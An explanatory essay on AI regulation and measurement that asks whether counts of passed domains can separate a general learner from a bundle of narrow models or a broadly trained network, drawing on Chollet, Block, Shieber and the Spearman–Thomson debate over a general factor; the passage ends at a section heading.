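# Can domain counts tell one general learner from a bundle of narrow AI systems?

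## Three kinds of system that can earn the same domain count

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of work they can do. A chess program only plays chess. A chatbot such as ChatGPT drafts letters, writes software, explains tax rules and will attempt a game of chess. Researchers call the chess program narrow and the chatbot general, or general-purpose. Several proposals for regulating AI would restrict general systems and leave narrow ones largely alone.

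Any such rule needs a way to decide which systems are general. A regulator could list several fields, test the system in each, and treat it as general if it does well in enough of them. But a system can do well in many fields for different reasons. It may pick up new skills easily, it may consist of many specialised programs behind a single chat window, or its developer may have trained it on material from every field on the list.

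### How to make a domain count

A domain is a named area of competence, such as law, chess or protein design. To count domains, someone has to list them and set a pass mark for each. If a system scores *s*ᵢ in domain *i* and the pass mark is *p*ᵢ, its domain count is the number of domains in which *s*ᵢ ≥ *p*ᵢ. With a pass mark of 70 in each domain, a system that scores 95 in law, 71 in chess and 69 in protein design has a count of 2. A rule also needs a breadth threshold, the count above which a system is legally general.

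Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, describe a proposal of this sort that Moës made while the European Union was drafting its AI Act. The EU would publish an official list of tasks, and a system would be general-purpose if one could reasonably foresee it carrying out a broad range of them, say ten or more, "without substantial modification". This rule counts tasks in the same way as others count domains, though tasks are smaller. Moës offered it as a stopgap and would have preferred a standard EU test suite with a minimum score.

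The EU had no such list, so Uuk and colleagues looked at possible substitutes. O*NET, an American database of occupations, has about 19,500 task statements and also groups work into some 300 broader activities. BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, has 213 tasks. Ten passes would mean something different on each. Some entries also overlap. O*NET lists "recommending" economic policies separately from "advising" on them, so a program that only writes policy memos could get two passes for one ability. A legal program would get one pass on a list with a single entry for law and three on a list that splits law into contract, tax and crime.

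The pass mark matters as much as the list. Uuk and colleagues point out that a crude autocomplete program could in theory write the rest of a complex report, though it would do so poorly. With no pass mark, or a very low one, almost any program that produces text would count as general.

### Why breadth attracts regulators

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, makes the clearest case for treating breadth as a warning sign. Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wants governments to block superhuman general-purpose AI and encourage powerful specialised tools instead. He argues that the abilities of specialised systems are easier to predict. A strong chess program may make moves that no person could foresee, but it generally won't do anything except play chess. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text, and it turned out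 to have many abilities that its trainers neither predicted nor intended. On this view, a regulator should worry about breadth because the developer of a broad system may not know what else it can do.

Aguirre sees the most acute risk in systems that combine three properties: generality, autonomy (acting without much human oversight) and intelligence (expert-level performance). He does not consider generality dangerous on its own. He would require developers to register a system with a national authority before training if it is strong in two of these properties, and to first get the authority's approval for a safety plan if it is strong in all three. So if a system is already autonomous and expert, the judgment about its generality decides whether the developer only has to register it or needs approval. He would also impose strict liability (liability without proof of fault) on systems that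 combine all three, but exempt those with a fixed and quite limited range of tasks.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that rules aimed at a general-purpose system as a whole tend to be broad and shallow. Software that only screens job applicants or scores loans raises a familiar set of concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability, and lawmakers can write coherent rules for it. A general-purpose system can do the same jobs and many others. The difficulty of regulating it comes from the number of uses, so it would be the same if the system had a separate program for each use.

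A bill in the US Congress also uses a breadth test. In September 2026 two progressive lawmakers, Sanders and Casar, proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would outlaw, among other things, systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Their summary gives no number for "broad". The bill remains in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

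### Models, systems and two meanings of ability

Much of the confusion about breadth comes from using "model" and "system" interchangeably. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a *model* is a set of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) together with the architecture (the computation that uses those numbers). A *system* is one or more models plus an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects everything. In early 2023, ChatGPT was a system and GPT-3.5 was the model inside it. Companies don't always keep to this distinction. Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers safety filters that belong to the product around the model.

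*Skill* is measured performance on a given task, however the performer acquired it. *Generalisation ability* is the ability to handle tasks unlike those met before. A bus driver who has driven the same route for ten years has a great deal of skill at that route. She would show generalisation ability by driving an unfamiliar lorry in a city she has never visited. In people, skill is decent evidence of wider ability, because they have to learn tasks such as driving a bus route. It is much weaker evidence in machines because, as Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a developer can produce skill with enough training data.

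### Three systems, twenty passes

Suppose a regulator has a list of 20 domains, with law, chess and protein design among them, and tests three systems on it.

System A is a *bundle* of 20 specialised models that the user reaches through one chat window. A component called a *router* sends each request to one of the models. A question about a lease goes to the law model, and a chess position goes to the chess model.

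System B is a *broadly trained network*. It is a single model, and its developers trained it on data from all 20 domains.

System C is a *general learner*. It is also a single model, but its developers trained it on only 12 of the domains. For each of the other eight, they gave it brief instruction, perhaps a few pages of rules and a handful of worked examples, and it reached the pass mark.

| | A: bundle | B: broadly trained network | C: general learner |
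|---|---|---|---|
| Models that do the work | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Domains in the training data | 20, one per model | 20 | 12 |
| Domains learned from short instruction | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Domains passed | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A, B and C all have a count of 20, so all three would clear a threshold of ten. A finer scale would not separate them if it also measured only where a system succeeds. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), whose five degrees of generality appear in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), object to a plain split between narrow and general. Their scale runs from mastery of one task, through several domains and then most of them, to the full range of human cognitive work. Only the lowest degree mentions transfer, describing an agent that cannot carry its ability over even to closely related domains. The higher degrees depend only on where the agent succeeds, so A, B and C would share one.

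Suppose also that each system scores exactly 90 in every domain. Then the regulator cannot tell them apart even with the whole score sheet, because scores don't show how a system achieved them. Real scores will never match this neatly, and their irregularities may hold some clues, but a domain count discards them.

To recognise A, an observer has to look inside the system and count its models. Sun and colleagues offer a usable test, which treats trained parts as one model when they work together to produce a single inference and cannot do so on their own. A's law model could answer legal questions with the other 19 switched off, so it is a separate model. A *mixture-of-experts* network, in which a routing mechanism activates different groups of parameters for different inputs, looks a lot like A in a diagram. But its "experts" cannot work separately, so Sun and colleagues treat the whole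 network as one model.

Looking inside helps much less with B and C, since each is one network. The observer needs an accurate training history that shows which domains the data covered and how much instruction C received in the remaining eight. If thousands of chess games had slipped into C's training data unnoticed, its pass in chess would be the same sort of achievement as B's.

The other option is to test all three on a *held-out domain*, a twenty-first field that neither the systems nor their developers have prepared for. A has no specialist for it, so the router can only pass the request to whichever model seems closest. C has learned eight domains from short instruction and might well learn another. We can't predict B's result, because its developers covered every domain on the list and B never had to learn a new one during the test.

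With C, whoever counts the domains must also decide where the eight extra skills are. Under Sun and colleagues' definitions, an instruction in the prompt, the text that the model receives at the time of use, is outside the model. A prompt that a user types is outside the system too, but one that the developers store in the product's configuration can be part of the system. In that case, the model alone might pass 12 domains while the system passes 20. If the developers instead used the instruction to adjust the model's parameters, the model alone passes all 20. Moës's phrase "without substantial modification" raises the same difficulty, because someone has to decide whether a few pages of rules are a modification.

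### Two doubts about a high count

A sceptic may call a system that has passed 20 domains "just a lot of narrow AI". The sceptic could have either of two doubts in mind.

The *many-parts doubt* is that the skills are in separate components, so no single component is good at more than one domain. The *broad-training doubt* is that the developers supplied data for every domain on the test, so the passes are no evidence that the system can learn new ones. Both doubts apply to A, because its parts are separate and each was prepared for its own domain. Only the broad-training doubt applies to B. Neither applies to C if its history is accurate.

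The doubts call for different remedies. A regulator can address the many-parts doubt by counting each model separately. System A then becomes 20 models with a count of 1 each, plus a router that only sorts requests, while system B is a single model and keeps its count of 20. Testing on held-out domains addresses the broad-training doubt, but a good result would not show how many parts the system has. For example, a product that trains a new specialist from a few examples whenever it is given a task in an unfamiliar field would behave like a general learner, even though it is built as a bundle of specialists.

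Aguirre's proposals show why the doubts should be kept separate. He defines strong generality as a wide scope of application, performance on tasks for which nobody deliberately trained the model, and a significant ability to learn new tasks. A domain count is evidence only about scope. C meets the whole definition, while A, as described, meets only the part about scope. Yet Aguirre accepts that a system made of parts can be general. A chapter of *Keep the Future Human* recommends composite systems in which no component comes close to artificial general intelligence and only the whole is "highly general and highly capable". He prefers them because people can monitor and control how the parts work together. The number of parts therefore matters to him mainly because it affects control, and a system like A could be very broad and still be the kind of system he wants built.

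A, B and C are simplified types, and actual products mix them. Aguirre describes recent systems as a core model, sometimes with several other models for narrower jobs, plus tools such as web search and software that links the pieces. The core model has usually trained on a large fraction of all the good text ever written, so it is hard to name a domain that its data certainly left out. One product might reach the same count of 20 by passing nine domains because of dedicated components, eight because of its training data and three because a user explained the task well.

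Whether a regulator needs to distinguish A, B and C depends on the purpose of the rule. A regulator that wants to know which professions a product could serve tomorrow might treat them alike. One that shares Aguirre's worry about unforeseen abilities would want to know how each system is likely to behave in the twenty-first domain. A separate question is whether anyone can distinguish the three systems using a domain count.

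## Theoretical arguments about skill, learning and breadth

Two founders of AI defined the field in ways that lead to opposite readings of a domain count. In 1968, Marvin Minsky defined AI as the science of making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. If intelligence is no more than that, a system that passes 20 domains has shown a lot of it, whether it is a bundle, a broadly trained network or a general learner. John McCarthy cared more about tasks that were new to the machine. In a later paraphrase of his view, AI is about machines doing tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". By that standard, only the eight domains that C learned from short instruction count, not A's and B's 20 passes.

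Chollet compares the two definitions and sides with McCarthy. His argument is the fullest version of the broad-training doubt.

### How a developer buys skill

Skill is weaker evidence of wider ability in machines than in people, and Chollet illustrates this with chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers found that they had learned little about human thought from the project, and that neither the program nor its methods could be applied to anything but similar board games.

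A developer can "buy" skill, in Chollet's phrase, by building knowledge into a program. In the 1960s, for example, a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests. Chollet argues that in such cases the developer solves the puzzles and the program only carries out the solution.

The other way is to supply data. Chollet's example is a hashtable, a store that files each item under a key so that a program can find it quickly. In his version, similar inputs get the same key. Given a new input, the program finds the nearest one in its store and repeats the response recorded for it. The program learns from data, but how far it can generalize beyond that data depends on how the keys group the inputs, and adding entries doesn't change this. It can still master any task for which someone can generate unlimited examples, such as a video game, because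 the developer can keep filling the store until every situation has a close enough neighbour.

The amount of data this takes varies enormously. If five quantities describe each moment of a simple driving game, and each has 20 distinguishable values, the store needs 20⁵ entries, one for each combination of values. That is 3.2 million entries, which would fit on a phone. With ten such quantities, it would need about ten trillion.

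Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It beat top human players after training on 45,000 years' worth of play, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found strategies that beat it reliably. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

Researchers had already tried to measure more than a single skill by combining several tests, as GLUE and SuperGLUE do for language. Chollet objects that developers know all the tasks in advance and can prepare for each of them, so adding more "does not produce a qualitatively different kind of evaluation". A domain count is the same kind of test, so a developer that can prepare a system to pass in one domain can do so in 20, one at a time.

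Chollet's argument assumes unlimited data, which nobody has. He cites evidence that 30 million training situations were not enough for a deep learning model (a neural network with many layers) to learn to drive a car by plain imitation. When a developer can't densely cover the possible situations with training examples, a good score must reflect some ability to go beyond those examples. So Chollet shows that a developer could have achieved any given pass with enough data, but not that it did. He also accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when people only want the system to do the task exactly as specified.

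In 2019 Chollet thought that deep learning models were much like his hashtable, in that they could reach any level of skill but only where their data was dense. He was judging the systems of that year, and he allowed that later methods might generalise better. He insisted only that high skill would not be enough to prove that they did.

### New to the system, or new to its developer

When we say a system can handle new situations, we need to specify to whom they are new. Chollet distinguishes *system-centric generalisation*, the ability to handle situations the system itself has not met, from *developer-aware generalisation*, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met.

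If an engineer studies 1,000 photographs and writes fixed rules for sorting them, the program has learned nothing, so in one sense every photograph is new to it, including those 1,000. A developer-aware test would use only photographs that the engineer had never seen. Chollet points out that these two senses of "new" become the same if one treats the developer as part of the system.

System C looks a little less impressive by this standard. Its training data left out eight domains, so its passes there show system-centric generalisation. But its developers chose the instructions for those domains. They may have tried many versions of the chess instructions before one worked, in which case some of the skill came from the people who wrote them. To rule that out, an examiner would have to choose the domains and write the instructions without the developers' help.

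Chollet also ranks generalisation by how far a system gets from what it was ready for:

- With no generalisation, nothing is uncertain. His example is a program that plays tic-tac-toe by working through every possible position.
- Local generalisation, or robustness, covers new examples of a familiar task after dense training. A program that has seen many labelled pictures of cats and dogs can sort new ones.
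- Broad generalisation, or flexibility, covers a whole category of related tasks without further human help, including situations that the creators could not foresee. A robot that could make coffee in any stranger's kitchen would have it.
- Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet saw it only in humans and perhaps other animals. He uses "generality" for the version that spans the range of human tasks.

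This scale and a domain count can rank systems differently. The coffee robot might generalise broadly with a count of only 1, for household work. System A has a count of 20, but its passes show only local generalisation in each domain.

### Chollet's formula applied to A, B and C

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains for the prior knowledge and experience it uses. He then writes this as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of a system over a set of tasks is:

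*I* = average over tasks *T* of [ *ω* × *θ* × Σ Pr(*C*) × *GD* ÷ (*P* + *E*) ]

Most of the symbols represent amounts of information, measured by the length of computer programs. *S* is the shortest program that reaches the required skill on a task, and H(*S*) is its length. H(*S* | *X*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *S* when given *X* as input, not counting the length of *X*. If *X* contains most of the solution, H(*S* | *X*) is small.

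- *T* is a task. The set of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope, contains those that someone values and that the system can learn to the required level.
- *θ* is the required skill, and *ω* is the value that whoever does the measuring places on reaching it.
- *C* is a curriculum, a particular course of training, and Pr(*C*) is its probability. The sum Σ includes only the courses that bring the system up to *θ*, so a system that gets there half the time receives about half the credit.
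- *P* stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts on the task. It equals [H(*S*) − H(*S* | starting system)] ÷ H(*S*).
- *E* stands for experience. At each step of training, Chollet takes the amount by which the new data could shorten what is still missing from the solution. *E* is the sum of these amounts, divided by H(*S*). Repetition costs nothing once a system has absorbed the point, but a slow learner's *E* keeps growing.
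- *GD* is generalisation difficulty. Take the starting system together with the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training examples. *GD* is the share of the solution that is still missing. (Chollet's prose calls it the share that these things explain, but his formula gives the share that they leave unexplained.)

A system therefore scores highly if it gets a long way beyond its training with little to go on.

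This example uses invented numbers for the three systems. It sets *ω* and *θ* to 1 and assumes that each system has one course of training that always succeeds. It also assumes that *P*, *E* and *GD* add up to 1, so a system must work out by generalising whatever it neither starts with nor gets from its instructor. Measurement starts when the finished product arrives at the regulator's office.

| | *P* | *E* | *GD* | *GD* ÷ (*P* + *E*) |
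|---|---|---|---|---|
| A domain the developers prepared the system for | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A domain that C learned from short instruction | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.50 |

All of A's and B's domains belong in the top row, so each system scores about 0.05. C has 12 domains in the top row and eight in the bottom row, so it averages about 0.63, about twelve times as high. If C's training data had accidentally included thousands of chess games, chess would move to the top row and C's score would drop to about 0.56.

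A and B get the same score, so the number of parts in a system doesn't affect its score. A's idle specialists don't lower its score when it plays chess, because *P* covers only knowledge relevant to the task, and Chollet notes that irrelevant knowledge adds almost nothing. Breadth doesn't raise the score either, because the formula averages over tasks. A system that learns three tasks very efficiently would score higher than one that learns 20 a little less efficiently. Chollet treats scope as a separate property and would compare two systems only on tasks that both can learn.

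No regulator could fill in the table for a real product. Gurevich (2024) shows in *On a measure of intelligence* that the choice of programming language can drastically change the numbers. Suppose that in one language the missing part of a solution takes 1 unit of code and the whole solution takes 100, so *GD* is 0.01. In a language where every program is a million units longer, the ratio becomes 1,000,001 to 1,000,100, and *GD* is almost 1. Fixing one language in advance would help, but no program can compute these lengths in general, or even always estimate them to within a fixed margin of error.

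Gurevich calls Chollet's article a must-read and thinks its approach doesn't depend on the mathematics, which can serve as inspiration. He also asked Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist with his own theory of "educability", about the definition. Valiant replied that Chollet has a model, but that he would like to know which real-world phenomenon it corresponds to.

Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, tried to replace the formula with something a computer can calculate. In their test, a system reads a task description in English and writes a program for it in a special language, in which programs are networks of ready-made steps. They estimate a task's difficulty by comparing its model answer with the closest programs in the training set. This produces a number only for tasks that fit their language. It also requires the training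 set, but a regulator with full access to B's training data could look up which domains it covered.

### Whether a store could be large enough

René Descartes argued that sufficiently broad performance proves the presence of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes a passage in which he calls reason "a universal instrument". He thought a machine needs a particular part for each action, so in practice it could never have enough parts to cope with everything that life brings. In modern terms, he thought nobody could build a big enough bundle of narrow systems.

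*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine to show that this doesn't follow as a matter of logic. The paper is about the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block imagines that a large, very well-funded team lists every conversation that could be typed in an hour in which one party's replies all make sense. To keep those replies consistent, the programmers might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine picks at random one of the conversations that begin with it and types the next line. After each further message from the judge, it narrows the list to the conversations that match everything typed so far and picks again.

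Block's machine would answer sensibly whatever the judge typed. Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence on display belongs to the programmers, one of whom thought of any clever pun it makes.

Block extends the idea from conversation to behaviour in general. An intelligent creature could have senses that register only a finite number of inputs in a given time, so a team could in principle catalogue responses to all of them. If he is right, even a test that asked every possible question would not settle whether a system is intelligent. Chollet objects to tests that developers can anticipate, but Block's machine would also pass a surprise test.

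Block also describes a man named Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones is in effect a router, and nobody who knew the trick would call him a genius. The doubt about system A because it has many parts rests on a similar intuition, that the skill belongs to the components and the part the user talks to only passes it on.

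An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block replies that it only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. He estimates the number of conversations himself, starting from a figure of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences 20 words long and supposing, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He suggests ways to reduce the storage needed, such as restricting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, or combining a small number of stored conversations with a set of tricks, but admits that these only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

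This is a fair philosophical answer, but it need not concern a regulator, because nobody could build a machine bigger than the universe. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) agrees that Block's machine is logically possible, but asks what a judge who accepted a tiny chance of error could conclude about any machine that might physically exist.

Shieber compares the judge to someone throwing darts at random at a black board with a red patch of unknown size. If 75 of 100 darts land on red, the patch probably covers about three quarters of the board. Likewise, a judge who asks random questions can estimate what share of all possible questions the machine can handle. If it can handle fewer than half, the chance that it gets more than three quarters of the judge's questions right is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. So a modest sample can demonstrate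 a general capacity. Shieber adds that, under a weak assumption about what is physically possible, a machine that passes cannot be relying on a store that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. He does not claim that passing proves intelligence, only that Block has not shown otherwise.

*On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) questions Block's verdict on the table. Someone might write a computational model of a human mind, then use software to "optimise" it step by step into a giant table. McDermott argues that anyone who would credit the model with mental states should credit the table with the same ones. Similarly, a bundle could come from a general learner. If the learner wrote 20 specialist programs, an inspector who opened the finished product would find only specialists.

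Shieber's reply is convincing about conversation, but it doesn't show that a domain count can identify a general learner. Nobody can store an answer to every legal question, so if A's law model does well on fresh ones, it must be generalising within law. Across domains, though, a developer needs only one specialist for each entry on the list. About 300 specialists would cover all the broad activities in O*NET. That would be expensive, but the number of specialists grows in proportion to the list, whereas the size of Block's store multiplies with every sentence. Contrary to Descartes, a machine can have enough parts if someone else has drawn up a finite list of what it will have to do.

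The combinatorial explosion does return if a test combines domains. Twenty domains make 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million combinations in all. Nobody could prepare a separate specialist for every combination. A patent dispute over an engineered protein, for example, requires knowledge of both law and protein design, and a router that passes each request to a single specialist would probably handle it badly. A rule that sets a separate pass mark for each domain doesn't test these combinations.

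### What ten held-out domains can show

Shieber's dartboard suggests testing for gaps between domains by drawing held-out domains at random. The numbers here are invented to show how such a test would work and where it would stop working.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the system is a general learner, divided by the probability of the same result if it is a bundle of narrow systems. Multiplying the prior odds that the system is a learner by this ratio gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

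A, B and C are all certain to pass the 20 announced domains. The likelihood ratio between any two of them is therefore 1, so the count doesn't favour any of them, and adding more announced domains won't change that.

Now the regulator picks ten held-out domains. If a learner, given brief instruction, passes each with probability 0.9, it passes all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A bundle passes a domain only if one of its specialists covers it. If its specialists cover 60% of the space of possible domains, it passes all ten with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. A learner is therefore about 58 times as likely as the bundle to pass all ten. If a system does so, a regulator who began with even odds would be about 98% confident that it is a learner. A regulator who had thought bundles a hundred times as common as learners would be about 37% confident.

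The result depends heavily on the bundle's coverage:

| Share of domain space the bundle covers | Chance the bundle passes all ten | Ratio in favour of the learner |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.006 | 58 |
| 80% | 0.11 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 0.35 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.60 | 0.58 |

If the bundle has an 80% chance of passing each domain, the regulator can make up for a weak test by adding domains. A perfect record on 40 held-out domains would give a likelihood ratio of about 111 in favor of the learner. At 90%, the bundle and the learner are equally likely to pass each domain, so adding domains can't separate them. At 95%, a perfect record is evidence for the bundle, because the learner is more likely to fail at least one domain.

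The same calculation applies to system B, where coverage is the share of domains its training data reached. For core models of the kind Aguirre describes, this share could be very high. Held-out domains therefore help distinguish the systems only while the bundle or the network has gaps in its coverage.

All of this assumes that the ten results are independent, meaning that passing one domain doesn't change the chance of passing the next. That could easily be false. Suppose that all ten held-out domains are unfamiliar board games. A bundle then passes all ten if it contains a good general specialist in board games, and otherwise fails all ten. Its probability of passing all ten is 0.6 instead of 0.006. If the learner also passes either all ten or none, its probability of passing all ten is 0.9. The ratio falls from 58 to 1.5, and the regulator learns no more from the ten domains than from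 one.

The choice of domains can also mislead. Shieber's calculation requires a uniformly random sample, but no complete list of domains exists to sample from. A regulator will tend to choose fields in which it can write an exam and find someone to mark it. Those fields also have textbooks, past papers and experts who post answers online, so developers are likely to have data on them. A bundle might cover 60% of all domains but 90% of those a regulator would think of testing, which would make the ratio 1. Finally, a held-out domain stops being held out once developers hear about it, so a regulator needs ten new ones to repeat the test.

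### Measuring the cost of a new skill

When a system covers so many domains that passing a test no longer shows whether it can learn or was only prepared in advance, an examiner has to measure how much experience it needs to learn a new skill. For a fair comparison, Chollet says the systems should face tasks that all of them can learn, aim for the same level of skill and start with similar knowledge. The most intelligent system is then the one that reaches that level with the least experience.

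An examiner could test each system before any instruction and again after it has seen some worked examples. Suppose the pass mark in a new domain is 70. System A has a specialist for that domain and scores 88 both before and after instruction. System C scores 25 at first and 74 after ten examples. A fourth system, D, also starts at 25 but needs 10,000 examples to reach 74. A domain count would record one pass for each system. The learning curves show that A was already prepared, C learned quickly, and D needed a number of examples that a patient developer could supply in almost any field.

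Similar starting knowledge is the hard condition to meet. Chollet thinks it is generally impractical to measure a system's prior knowledge in full, so he recommends comparing only systems with much the same knowledge. A low first score doesn't show that a system lacks relevant knowledge. A model that has read the rules of hundreds of card games may fail a test on an invented one until someone explains it, then learn it from ten examples because it varies only slightly from games the model has read about. Its quick progress would be real and useful, but would give little idea of how it would do in a field with nothing closely similar in its training data.

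Chollet's solution was the ARC tests, puzzles with small coloured grids that require only the basic knowledge of objects, goals, numbers and space he believes people are born with. They make starting knowledge more equal, but they have little to do with law or protein design. By Chollet's own guidelines, someone would still have to show that success on the puzzles predicts success at real work.

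## Statistical evidence from scores on many benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ranked models on each of its benchmarks and compared the rankings. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Pairs of benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, still had a median correlation of 0.68.

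One ability might produce all these scores. If so, a regulator could measure that ability instead of deciding which domains to list. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether test scores support the same inference about people.

### Spearman's argument for a general factor

People who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the *positive manifold*. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, proposed that a single underlying variable, the *general factor* or *g*, explains this pattern.

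Suppose each test score depends partly on *g* and partly on something specific to that test. A test's *loading* is its correlation with *g*. Two tests then correlate only because both depend on *g*, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. For example, tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 correlate at 0.56.

In Spearman's theory, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on a general factor. The six correlations among four tests therefore depend on only four loadings, and r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃, where r₁₂ is the correlation between tests 1 and 2. In a full table of correlations, each column should be a multiple of every other, apart from sampling error.

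Spearman also considered what the correlation table would look like without *g*. If three tests shared a memory ability and three others shared a verbal one, tests would correlate highly within each group and not at all between groups, so the table would consist of separate blocks. He concluded that proportional columns proved there was a general factor.

### Thomson's dice

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, pointed out that Spearman had assumed the groups don't overlap. If tests a, b and c share one ability while c, d and e share another, the two blocks of correlated tests overlap at c.

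Thomson made his case with 145 dice and ten made-up "tests". Of the dice, 109 counted towards only one test each. The other 36 counted towards several, but never more than five, so there was nothing resembling a general factor. He and his students threw all 145 dice for each of 36 imaginary boys and added up each boy's score on each test. He applied Spearman's formula, which gives a value of 1 if a general factor is present. Four pairs of columns in the table of correlations were reliable enough to use under Spearman's rules, and their average was 1.04. (The correction for sampling error can push the result above 1.) A stricter version of the formula gave 1.01. Thomson calculated that it would take scores from more than a thousand boys even to begin to tell his arrangement from a real general factor.

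He added that general ability might still exist, since he had shown only that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish it from overlapping groups. He also conceded that he had chosen the overlaps deliberately.

His later *sampling model* leaves the overlaps to chance. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, traces its mature form to 1950 and 1951. In this version, the mind contains a large number *N* of small, independent abilities, which Thomson called bonds. A test draws at random on a share *p* of them. Two tests with shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ use *p*₁*N* and *p*₂*N* bonds, and on average they have *p*₁*p*₂*N* in common. If all bonds matter equally, the expected correlation is the number in common divided by the geometric mean of the two totals:

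*r* = *p*₁*p*₂*N* ÷ √(*p*₁*N* × *p*₂*N*) = √(*p*₁*p*₂)

Take 10,000 bonds and two tests that draw on 64% and 49% of them. The tests use 6,400 and 4,900 bonds and share about 3,136. Dividing 3,136 by √(6,400 × 4,900), which is 5,600, gives 0.56. Two more tests, with shares of 0.36 and 0.25, complete the table:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 (*p* = 0.64) | | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
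| Test 2 (*p* = 0.49) | 0.56 | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Test 3 (*p* = 0.36) | 0.48 | 0.42 | | 0.30 |
| Test 4 (*p* = 0.25) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | |

A single factor with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 fits every correlation exactly. Spearman's check also holds, since 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168. The factor accounts for 43.5% of the variance in the scores, compared with the 40 to 50% typical of a general factor in people. Yet the model contains only small abilities and no general one. About 282 of the 10,000 bonds enter all four tests by chance, but on their own they would produce a correlation of only 0.05 between tests 1 and 2.

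Tredoux thinks Thomson's model still contains *g*, because any bond can contribute to any test, which makes each bond a small piece of general ability, and √*p* is just the loading under another name. He has a point about √*p*, since the model never explains why one test draws on more bonds than another. But both descriptions fit the same table, so we can't use the correlations to choose between them. Later researchers worked out how to fit Thomson's model to real test scores and, in *Measuring mental capacity*, called it "statistically indistinguishable" from Spearman's.

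Psychologists who reject the sampling model mostly rely on other evidence. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) lists three objections from Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on the general factor, and some seemingly unrelated tests correlate more strongly than closely related ones. Brain damage also sometimes destroys one specific ability, which should not happen if every ability depends on bonds scattered throughout the mind.

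In a language model, the bonds might be pieces of knowledge and technique, such as grammar, arithmetic or the habit of checking every option in a multiple-choice question. Each benchmark would draw on some of them. This describes system B, the broadly trained network, better than system A, whose specialists share no parts.

### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas and colleagues offer another explanation, *mutualism*, in which abilities start out uncorrelated and then support each other's growth. For example, a child with a better short-term memory can develop better strategies, and those strategies make the memory more efficient.

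They compare the mind to a lake. If lakes with clean water also tended to have more fish and more kinds of plants, a statistician could extract a general factor of lake quality. Biologists would not need to look for one substance behind this factor, because the parts of an ecosystem affect each other.

In the model, the level *x*ᵢ of ability *i* changes over time as follows:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

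Here *a*ᵢ is a growth rate, *K*ᵢ is the limit that ability *i* would reach by itself, and *M*ᵢⱼ is how strongly ability *j* boosts it. The sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when *x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ, so boosts from other abilities raise the final level.

Suppose there are two abilities, and each adds half its own level to the other. A person whose limits would be 10 and 4 without this help ends up at 16 and 12. If these unaided limits are independent and vary equally across people, the final levels correlate at 0.8, even though the equations contain no general factor *g*.

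Practice on computer code might also improve a single network's logic. Such transfer between domains would be relevant to how well the network would cope with a new domain. It would not happen in a bundle whose specialists trained separately. We can't tell from benchmark scores alone whether transfer or separate training produced them.

### Factor analyses of language models

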